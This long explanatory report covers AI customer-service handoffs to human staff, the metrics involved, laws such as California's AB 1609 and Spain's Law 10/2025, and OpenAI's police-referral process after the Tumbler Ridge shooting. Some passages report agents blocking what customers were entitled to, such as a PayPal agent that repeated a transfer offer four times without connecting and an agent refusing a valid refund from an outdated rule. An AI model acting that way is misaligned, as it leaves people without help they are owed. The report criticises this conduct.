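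A mystery shopper can hear a restaurant employee join the conversation but cannot detect a worker in another country entering the order, so the study cannot rule out an arrangement like Presto's. Hi Auto (2025) reports that its system completes more than 93% of orders across nearly 1,000 restaurants. In 2021, Presto's executives understood that people supported Hi Auto's software to some extent, and it is unclear whether people still do. A chain buying such a system should ask what share of orders it completes without help from anyone, in the restaurant or elsewhere.

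Some restaurants still send phone orders straight to people elsewhere. Sacra's *Voice AI Transforming Restaurant Operations* reports that Tarro, which routes restaurants' phone calls to remote staff, had about 3,500 restaurant customers. Sacra groups Tarro with voice-AI companies, but callers who reach these staff are speaking to a human representative.

### When an agent should hand over

Firms commonly hand a conversation from the AI to a person when the customer asks for one, the AI's confidence is low, the topic is sensitive, or the AI has failed repeatedly.

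A customer's request for a person is the clearest trigger, but the software has to recognise it. Customers may type "human", press zero, or write "this is useless, who can I talk to?" Many firms have the software offer to help once more before transferring. This is reasonable if the customer can refuse, but making customers ask several times mainly frustrates them.

The second trigger is low confidence. The agent can estimate how likely its reply is to be right, or the firm can generate several replies and see whether they agree. Staff need to check these estimates against scored conversations, since replies with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru* describes a voice agent at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, a US restaurant chain, that calls an employee when it doesn't understand a customer's question.

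The firm can set the confidence threshold by comparing costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's reply is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong reply and $C$ the cost of using a representative. If representatives are always right, the firm should hand over when

$$(1-p)L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer about a kettle costs the shop $40 and a representative costs $5, the agent should hand over when its confidence is below 87.5%. At 80% confidence, the expected cost of a mistake is $8, so handing over is cheaper. At 95% it is $2, so the agent should reply. For a question about a $400 oven, the threshold would rise to 98.75%. Lefevre's change to Presto's software lowered a threshold of this kind, which makes sense only if mistakes are cheap or the software's accuracy is higher than its confidence.

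An agent can be highly confident and still wrong. If the shop's only returns document is out of date, the agent may refuse the kettle refund with high confidence every time. Some topics should therefore go to a person however confident the agent is. A firm might list stolen accounts, a death in the family, legal threats and injuries caused by a product. The firm needs to review the list regularly, because each topic adds work for representatives and a new product may bring a new danger.

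A trigger based on repeated failure can catch problems that the other triggers miss. The agent can count failed tool calls, questions the customer has had to rephrase, and replies it has repeated. The count should carry over if the customer closes the chat and opens another.

The transfer itself can also fail. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes how Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The agent offered to connect her to a person, she typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times, and she never reached anyone. The agent had already detected that it could not help, so better confidence scores would not have helped. Software that detected the repeated offer could have given her a phone number. Staff should test the whole transfer process, including what happens when no representative is free.

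### What the representative needs to know

A handoff can put a customer in touch with a person and still waste her time if she has to start again. The representative needs to know who the customer is and how the agent checked, what she wants, what the agent told her, and which actions it took. For the kettle, the agent might pass on this note:

> The customer confirmed their identity with an email code. Their kettle, bought 35 days ago, is leaking. The agent refused a refund, citing a 30-day limit. The customer disputes this and asked for a person at 14:02. No refund has been submitted.

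Without the last sentence, the representative might pay a refund twice or assume that one is already on its way. If an action is unfinished, the note should give its exact status, such as "processing". It should also list any promises the agent made, since the customer will expect the firm to keep them.

A short summary is easier to use than a full transcript when someone is waiting, but an AI-written summary can contain mistakes. If this one left out the 30-day limit, the representative might not realise the agent had used an old rule. The software can reduce this risk by copying dates, amounts and payment statuses directly from the shop's records and linking the note to the transcript. The representative should also be able to mark the agent's answer as wrong so operations staff can correct it.

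The handoff also has to reach the right representative. Someone who handles returns may be unable to restore a stolen account. The agent can choose a queue based on the topic and the customer's language, but if it chooses the wrong one, the customer has to be transferred and wait again. In sensitive cases, the representative may need to recheck the customer's identity, because a thief could have fooled the agent and the representative is authorized to do more.

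### Why containment can rise while resolution falls

A firm can increase its containment rate just by making representatives harder to reach. Suppose the kettle shop hands customers over the first time they ask, and a manager changes this to the third time. Each column below covers 1,000 conversations.

| | First request | Third request |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to a representative | 300 | 200 |
| Solved by a representative | 270 | 180 |
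| Kept by the agent | 700 | 800 |
| Solved by the agent | 600 | 620 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Resolution rate | 87% | 80% |

The change keeps 100 more conversations with the agent. Representatives would have solved 90 of them, but the agent solves only 20. The containment rate rises by ten percentage points, and 70 more customers leave without a solution.

More generally, suppose a change moves a share $m$ of all conversations from representatives to the agent. If the agent solves a proportion $a$ of these and representatives would have solved $r$, then containment rises by $m$ and resolution changes by $m(a-r)$. In this example, resolution changes by $0.10 \times (0.20 - 0.90) = -0.07$. Both rates rise only if the agent does better than representatives on the conversations that move. The agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on these, because customers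 who ask for a person tend to have harder problems. Here, the agent solved 86% of the conversations it originally kept but only 20% of the ones that moved.

The manager will see the increase in containment the next day, but the fall in resolution takes longer to appear. T-Tech looked for that fall by counting customers who contacted the firm again within 48 hours. That count misses customers who give up and buy elsewhere, so the shop should also ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved. A customer who returns can raise the containment rate, because two failed chats with the agent count as two contained conversations.

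A firm that saves money each time its AI handles a conversation without a human representative has a reason to accept this trade-off. Some firms have reversed course on their own, including the payments company Klarna, which made human service easier to reach again. Legislators have begun to require other firms to provide human service.

### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text.

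The law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide that provide goods and services to customers living in California. A customer's account address determines whether they count as living there. Services count only if customers pay for them, and the law excludes services, or parts of services, that have a free option with a paid upgrade.

During its regular business hours, a covered firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. It can do this through a menu, a spoken request or a commonly understood command. Once a customer asks, the firm must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

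- connect the customer to a representative within 15 minutes
- offer a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, at which a representative will call or connect.

Pharmacies that must offer patients a consultation can instead return the call within one business hour. After the first connection, a firm must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and total waiting to one hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. The law does not require a firm to open a phone line or any other channel that it did not already offer on 1 January 2027. A firm that sells online and already has a customer-service line must display the number clearly on its website.

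A firm may not present its chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for one, the firm must clearly disclose that it is artificial, in the medium the customer is using. A voice agent would have to tell callers aloud. The law does not require a firm to disclose that people are helping its AI agent, even if those people type the agent's replies, as Presto had people enter its orders.

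The exemptions cover consumer reporting agencies, lines used only by employees or other businesses, and hospitals' communications about health care. Phone and water services are also exempt if they comply with the state's service rules. A firm does not break the law if an emergency, a technical outage or something else beyond its reasonable control prevents it from complying.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether each customer left waiting is a separate violation. If so, 1,000 such customers could cost a firm up to $9,995,000. If a court treated a month of failures as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company this large. A single long wait need not be a violation, because a firm also meets the good-faith requirement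 if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance.

### The argument over the 15 minutes

The bill was stricter at first. In January, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) announced that he wanted firms to provide a representative within five minutes, by chat or phone. Reason Foundation, a free-market research group, called the time limits too rigid in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), and argued that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's aims. Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith standard and the appointment option.

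Industry groups still opposed the bill. *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a June letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business associations, argued that a fixed time limit would push representatives to hurry, and that they might then make more mistakes or let a fraudster into an account. The associations said firms would also find it harder to put a stolen card or a gas leak ahead of a routine question, and might have to staff all day for their busiest hour. They also objected to treating the phone as the best channel, since customers often have to upload documents to prove who they are.

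Legislators accepted some of the coalition's requests before the final vote.

| The coalition's request in June | The final law |
|---|---|
| Use the account address to decide who lives in California | Accepted |
| Name outages and power shutoffs as valid excuses | Accepted |
| Count callbacks and appointments, with up to 48 hours to provide them | Counts appointments, but within one business day |
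| Let the AI try first, and apply the duty only if it cannot help | No such condition: the customer's request is enough |
| Clarify whether the first person must be able to solve the problem | No explicit requirement that they can |
| Cut penalties to $2,500 and then $5,000, with a chance to fix the first violation | Keeps $5,000 and $10,000, with no such chance |

A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. According to the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the union argued that customers get stuck in loops of scripted replies or wait on hold until the line drops, and that this can endanger their health, jobs and ability to meet basic needs. It also warned that AI would displace workers, so it has an interest in the outcome, as do the firms that would have to pay for more representatives.

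In its analysis, an Assembly committee answered the complaint about cost by pointing out that the good-faith standard had greatly reduced the burden. The committee also cited a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a person and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. Chatbots have improved since then, so the 35% figure may now be too low, but a customer can still need a person even when most others don't.

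The appointment option weakens the objection about staffing for the busiest hour, because a firm with a long queue can offer callbacks and spread the work over the next day. How many representatives it needs depends on how requests bunch together and has to be calculated separately. The option also makes the customer's right weaker, since a firm could comply with the law by giving someone who finds her account emptied at 4 p.m. on a Friday an appointment for 4 p.m. on Monday. CalChamber's worry about urgent cases is therefore a good reason for firms to put fraud at the front of the queue, which the law allows.

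The concern about rushed representatives is harder to dismiss. Researchers who watched representatives in Manila saw that time targets already governed much of their work. Although AB 1609 does not limit how long representatives may spend with customers, a manager without enough staff could meet its limit on waiting times by shortening conversations. Customers would then reach a person quickly and still leave without a solution. The law does not require firms to report their resolution rates.

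AB 1609 may also force some firms to rewrite their handoff rules, such as the four-request rule in the sample bank policy from *$\tau$-Knowledge*. The 15 minutes run from the request, so an agent that keeps offering its own help uses up the firm's time.

### Spain's three minutes and other rights to a person

Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette, the BOE (2025), is stricter. It bans firms from using automated replies as their only customer service. A customer who is talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. The person must answer in real time and identify themselves.

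Spain's law covers utilities, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, although separate rules for telecoms and finance take priority. It also applies to other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Many companies too small for California's law would fall under it. Unlike AB 1609, it also applies to central government.

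Firms must answer 95% of requests to speak to a person in under three minutes "on average". This wording mixes an average wait with a share of requests answered in time. If half the customers wait one minute and half wait four, the average is two and a half minutes, but only half reach a person within three. The firm would comply if the regulator enforced the average, but not if it counted individual waits.

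Under the Spanish law, a dissatisfied customer who has reached someone can also ask for a supervisor during the same conversation. If none is available within three minutes, the firm may call back the same working day. Firms may not cut off a call because the wait is too long. They must also be able to prove that they complied, which gives them a reason to record when each customer asked for a person.

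One provision requires the people who design and manage a firm's automated customer service to have suitable training, just as its representatives must. AB 1609 has no such requirement.

The law took effect on 28 December 2025. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), companies have 12 months to adapt, which puts their deadline four days before AB 1609 begins. The law's preamble mentions six months, so a firm relying on it would have prepared earlier.

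Other laws, several of which Elliott describes, give people a right to have a person review a decision, rather than a right to talk to one. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law has given people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions with serious effects. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request human review when an algorithm makes an important decision against them, in areas such as credit, housing, jobs or health care. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision. California already bars health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Georgia and Utah passed similar laws in 2026.

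These rights are stronger than AB 1609 in one respect, because reaching a representative does little good if that person cannot change the outcome. But they apply to far fewer cases. Elliott argues that Pollick's $125 loss would be too small for such laws to cover, and a refused refund for a kettle probably would be too.

The White House announced plans for a broader right in August 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was to begin writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it never proposed one.

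## Deciding whether to report a dangerous conversation

Customers know about the handoffs described so far and usually want them. But when a user tells a chatbot about a plan to kill someone, escalation staff may send the conversation to the police, and the user may not find out until officers arrive. Staff have to judge from typed messages whether a stranger is serious.

### From automatic flag to police referral

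OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT, which has four main steps.

1. Software scans messages and account behaviour for signs that a user has broken the rules. It includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review.
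3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, using structured criteria and, for difficult cases, advice from mental-health and behavioural experts. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

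Deciding on a ban is easier than deciding on a referral, because a user banned by mistake loses an account, which OpenAI can restore on appeal. But a ban does not make a dangerous person less dangerous, and it stops the company from seeing what that person plans next unless the company recognises them when they return.

OpenAI treats suicide and self-harm differently. Under an earlier policy, *Helping people when they need it most*, its reviewers did not report such cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The April 2026 policy describes directing these users to local crisis services. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get an alert if software and reviewers detect acute distress.

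OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many conversations the referrals came from. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

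### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not contact the police.

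Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

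In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

A process like OpenAI's can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy: the software does not detect the danger, the people who read the messages misjudge it, or the people who judge it correctly lack the authority to act.

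### Detection: one account found, one missed

Software picked out the first account from among hundreds of millions of users months before the attack, but the second account went unnoticed.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister. She promised that the company would better detect banned users who return and would periodically check how sensitive the automatic tools are to possible violence (O'Leary, 2026).

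A returning user who signs up with new details can be hard to recognise, but what they write gives the company another chance to notice them. In a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offered these figures in ChatGPT's defence, but they may also show a missed warning. Few users can have received that many refusals, so counting them might have prompted someone to review the account even without knowing whose it was. The filing also mentions the shooter's complaints about updates made in autumn 2025, so at least some of these conversations took place after the ban. It is unclear how many of the refusals concerned violence, or how they were divided between the two accounts.

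OpenAI has since announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that build up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Reuters reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (*OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

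### Judgement: what "credible and imminent" required

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the shooter's messages did not meet it.

The word "imminent" is a problem in a case like this. The attack came about eight months after staff discussed the account, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. Reviewers who applied the threshold exactly as written could have decided against a referral without making a mistake.

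Reviewers also had little evidence of whether the threat was credible, because they could see only what the user had typed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that local police had been to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs. She had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. The police were better placed than OpenAI to put these facts together, but nobody had told them about the chats.

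OpenAI has loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for staff to consider a referral, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The April 2026 policy drops "serious physical" before "harm" but keeps "imminent". If that account would now qualify, reviewers must be reading "imminent" more broadly than they did in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

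According to O'Leary, OpenAI had started revising the criteria "several months" before her letter, and so before the shooting. A careful company would recheck past cases against the new criteria. If the looser criteria were already in force by early February, rechecking accounts recently banned for violence could have brought this one back to investigators. O'Leary does not mention a recheck.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether the reviewers misread the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September neither the shooter's messages nor ChatGPT's replies were public, and that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province. By early December a federal judge had rejected the company's request to keep the chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

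### Authority: who made the decision

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September, and British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. No court has tested their allegations.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the investigators. They allege that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Lehane is not a defendant.

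Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, he said, and he denied that politics or public relations had played any part.

Kwon's quoted denial addresses who made the decision and why, but not whether investigators recommended a referral. The Wall Street Journal also reported that some employees urged one. British Columbia's suit repeats the claim that leaders overruled the safety team, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces that claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the suit does not independently confirm the newspaper's story.

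It makes sense for a second person to check a referral, because investigators can be wrong and a referral may send armed officers to someone's home. But managers who answer for the company's reputation may also worry about bad publicity. A firm could reduce this conflict of interest by letting its lead investigator contact the police directly, after taking legal advice, and requiring any manager who objects to record the reasons. O'Leary's letter promised direct contacts with Canadian police, so staff will know whom to call, but it did not say who at OpenAI makes the final decision.

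Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks internal rules are not enough. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who make money from them, and argued for independent regulation.

### How low the threshold should be

A lower threshold would catch more of the people who are dangerous but send the police to many more who are not. Suppose that in one year reviewers find 20,000 accounts with worrying talk of violence, that 20 of those users will go on to attack someone, and that a strict threshold produces 800 referrals. The 800 is roughly OpenAI's recent rate, and the other numbers are invented.

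| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred to the police | 800 | 8,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 8 | 16 |
| Other people among them | 792 | 7,984 |
| Future attackers not referred | 12 | 4 |

The lower threshold catches eight more attackers but also leads to 7,192 more referrals of people who would not have attacked anyone. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the change prevents four attacks, or one for about every 1,800 mistaken referrals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attack and each mistaken referral would do. Many people would accept 1,800 unnecessary police visits to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would to prevent a fist fight. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for talk of mass killing than for threats of less serious violence.

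The police can also check information that the company lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address. And a referral can be useful even if the person would never have carried out the attack. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on USA Today, reports that sheriff's officers then checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral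 helped the police deal with a real crime.

The harm from a mistaken referral can be serious too. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the child's life, but if the accusation is false, it led to an innocent man being jailed and separated from his son.

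The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida records had the same gap. Without the replies, an officer may not be able to tell whether a user was planning a crime, writing a story or responding to something the chatbot suggested. Companies should send both sides of the conversation when they make a referral.

The privacy objection applies well before anyone calls the police. In the illustrative example, reviewers read private messages from 20,000 people to find 20 attackers, and a lower threshold for human review would expose many more people's messages. Users discuss violence for many reasons, including fear, fiction and the news, and OpenAI acknowledges that software may not understand their intent.

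AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), another Chinese article on the Florida case, raises the possibility that users who fear monitoring will censor themselves. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might then stop mentioning them, so the chatbot could no longer suggest getting help and the company would lose its warning. The table doesn't account for this effect. If the lower threshold led 8 of the 20 future attackers to keep quiet, and still caught the same share of the rest, it would catch about 10 instead of 16 and lose most of its advantage over the strict threshold.

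The case for loosening the threshold somewhat is still strong, because OpenAI's 2025 wording could exclude a serious plan just because the attack was months away. A threshold based on how likely and how severe the violence is, with timing as only one consideration, would fix this without requiring staff to report every violent remark. OpenAI would also need to know how often its referrals help and how often they harm innocent people to set the threshold sensibly.

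### What the law requires

US law lets a provider voluntarily disclose a user's messages in an emergency but, as AppSo notes, sets no safety standard for deciding when to do so. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case about a patient who told his therapist he intended to kill a woman and later killed her.

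The comparison between reviewers and therapists does not fully support either side. A therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions, while a reviewer reads a stranger's messages. But OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for violence, and some of its employees reportedly recognised a danger in this one.

OpenAI has also made arguments that would end or move the cases without deciding whether it should have called the police. In September it sought to have dozens of the claims heard in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. In November it argued that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee should protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

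After the shooting, Eby called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Canada's Bill C-34 does not create one. Under the bill's first-reading text, a regulated chatbot must immediately interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or harm themselves, or to kill or seriously injure someone else. It must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them interact with a person. The operator does not have to tell the police, although the government could add further measures by regulation.

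The bill would instead require each operator to disclose to a new regulator its criteria and process, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police. The operator would also have to report how many notifications it made, which agencies it contacted and the circumstances of each case. The public version of the report would have to omit those circumstances and any notification details that could harm a criminal investigation. An operator with no referral process could apparently comply by reporting that it has none, but the regulator and the public would at least know that.

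British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Other critics worry that it goes too far. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would encourage companies to be overcautious. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

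The bill could still change. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. As drafted, the bill would also require operators to report the resources, including staff, that they devote to these duties.

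## Working out how many people are needed

Canada's bill would require staffing figures, but they would mean little unless operators split them by task, because each task grows for a different reason. If the kettle shop's traffic doubles, representatives will get about twice as many handoffs, but a change to the returns policy will still need only one correction.

### Handoffs grow with traffic

The shop's million conversations a month average about 1,370 an hour. Suppose 3,000 arrive in a busy hour and the agent has a containment rate of 80%. The remaining 600 reach a representative. At ten minutes each, they take 100 hours of work, so 100 people would be busy for the whole hour without a break.

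In general, if $n$ conversations arrive in an hour, the containment rate is $k$ and a handoff takes $h$ hours, the number of representatives busy at once is

$$a = n(1-k)h.$$

If containment falls to 75%, 750 customers need a person and the load rises to 125 representatives. This drop of five percentage points adds 25% to the work. The same drop from 90% would add 50%, because handoffs would go from 10% of conversations to 15%. The proportional increase is smaller when containment starts lower. CashPro Chat, Bank of America's agent for business customers, contains about 43% of inquiries, according to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, so the same drop would add only about 9%.

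Raising containment often saves less work than it seems to, because an improved agent usually takes over the easiest cases first. Suppose the shop raises containment from 80% to 83%, and the 90 extra conversations the agent keeps would have taken representatives four minutes each. Handoffs fall by 15%, but the load falls by only 6%, to 94 people. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a firm choosing its chatbot, staffing and transfer rules together. In some of their examples, the firm did best when it added a chatbot, did not cut staff, and changed how representatives worked so that customers got better service.

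Shorter handoffs also reduce the number of people needed. Bank of America (2026) reports that EricaAssist, a tool that guides more than 18,000 of its employees as they serve customers, has cut the average call by nearly a minute. If the kettle shop cut its handoffs from ten minutes to nine, it would need 90 busy representatives instead of 100, the same reduction as raising containment to 82%.

The shop's 200,000 monthly handoffs take about 33,300 hours. If each representative spends 120 hours a month with customers, not counting breaks, training, leave and quiet periods, the shop needs about 280 representatives.

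### Why waits grow sharply near full capacity

A team of exactly 100 could handle the busy hour only if customers arrived at even intervals and every handoff took ten minutes. But customers arrive in bursts, and representatives cannot use a quiet minute to serve people who have not arrived yet. A team with no spare time therefore never clears the queue that a burst leaves behind.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies a standard queueing formula to requests that AI agents send to people. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each hour and each of $c$ people can finish $\mu$ an hour, the average wait is

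$$W = \frac{P}{c\mu - \lambda},$$

where $P$ is the chance that a new arrival has to wait at all. The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity. At six handoffs an hour each, 101 representatives can finish 606, only six more than arrive. With 110 representatives the margin is 60. The formula gives these results for the shop's busy hour:

| Representatives | Share of time busy | Average wait | Customers waiting over 15 minutes |
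|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99% | about 9 minutes | about 20% |
| 105 | 95% | about 1 minute | about 0.03% |
| 110 | 91% | about 14 seconds | almost none |

Adding nine people, a 9% increase, cuts the average wait by a factor of more than 35. A manager who sees representatives idle 9% of the time may be tempted to cut those nine jobs.

The team of 110 could not keep up if containment fell to 75%. It can finish 660 handoffs an hour, but 750 would arrive, so the queue would grow by 90 every hour. If nobody gave up waiting, in less than two hours new arrivals would face a wait of more than 15 minutes, the limit in California's AB 1609. Firms can misjudge this load badly, as Australia's Commonwealth Bank did when it forecast its calls. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats how much to automate and how to allocate staff as one decision, which a firm has to keep adjusting as it learns how well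 the software and the people perform.

The formula assumes that customers arrive independently and wait as long as necessary. If the order tool breaks, hundreds may ask for a person at the same moment, and waits will be much longer than in the table. Some customers will also hang up, which shortens the queue without solving their problems.

Small teams need proportionally more spare people. A common rule of thumb is to staff for the load plus a multiple of its square root. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces this rule to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. With a multiple of one, a load of 100 requires 110 people and a load of 25 requires 30. In both cases, about a quarter of customers have to wait. If the shop split its representatives into four equal language teams, each with a load of 25, it would need 120 people to provide the same service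 as 110 working as one team.

Queues also matter when an agent needs a person's approval before it acts. In Besanson's example, an agent must get a manager's approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the software refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes. With a team as stretched as the 101 representatives, about a third of requests would time out. The firm would refuse those orders, whatever their merits, because it had too few staff. Besanson still prefers refusal to automatic approval, which would remove the human check just when the team was busiest.

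### Reading depends on what reviewers want to find

A random sample of 400 conversations is enough to estimate how often common faults occur, however many conversations the service handles. Reading the sample takes about 33 hours at five minutes per conversation. If the firm wants a separate estimate for each topic in each language, ten topics in three languages make 30 groups, and reading 400 conversations from each would take 1,000 hours.

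Finding rare faults takes far longer. Reviewers would need 2,500 hours to read the 30,000 conversations that give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault. That time doesn't depend on traffic either, as long as the firm defines a serious fault by its rate. But the shop may care more about how many customers a fault affects, which here is 100 a month. With ten times the traffic, a fault that affected 100 customers a month would occur in only one in 100,000 conversations, and reviewers would need 25,000 hours to have the same chance of finding it by random reading.

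The shop's model judge flagged 10,890 conversations in a month. Reviewers could read them in about 900 hours, or about an hour for each of the 900 real faults among them. Reading conversations at random would take about 83 hours per fault.

However, the list of flags grows with traffic, unlike a fixed sample. The shop could shorten the list by improving the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound conversations instead of 1%, reviewers would have about 1,900 flags to read, or 160 hours' work. Alternatively, they could read a random 1,000 of the original flags in 83 hours. That sample would include about 83 real faults, probably enough to reveal the common causes, but more than 800 affected customers would get no individual help. The number of reviewers therefore depends partly on whether the shop wants only to fix its agent or also to help each affected customer.

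### Corrections grow with what the agent covers

If the shop serves customers in three languages, an editor may have to correct three versions of the returns policy. A new product needs its own documents and test cases, and changing the model means rerunning the tests for every product.

The work of maintaining an assistant can depend on how many answers it holds. Ask Merrill, a Bank of America assistant for financial advisers, has about 10,000 answers, which staff refresh every year and update in between, according to American Banker. If each annual check took 15 minutes, the refresh would take 2,500 hours. About 23,000 people use Ask Merrill each month, but the refresh would take just as long if only 230 did.

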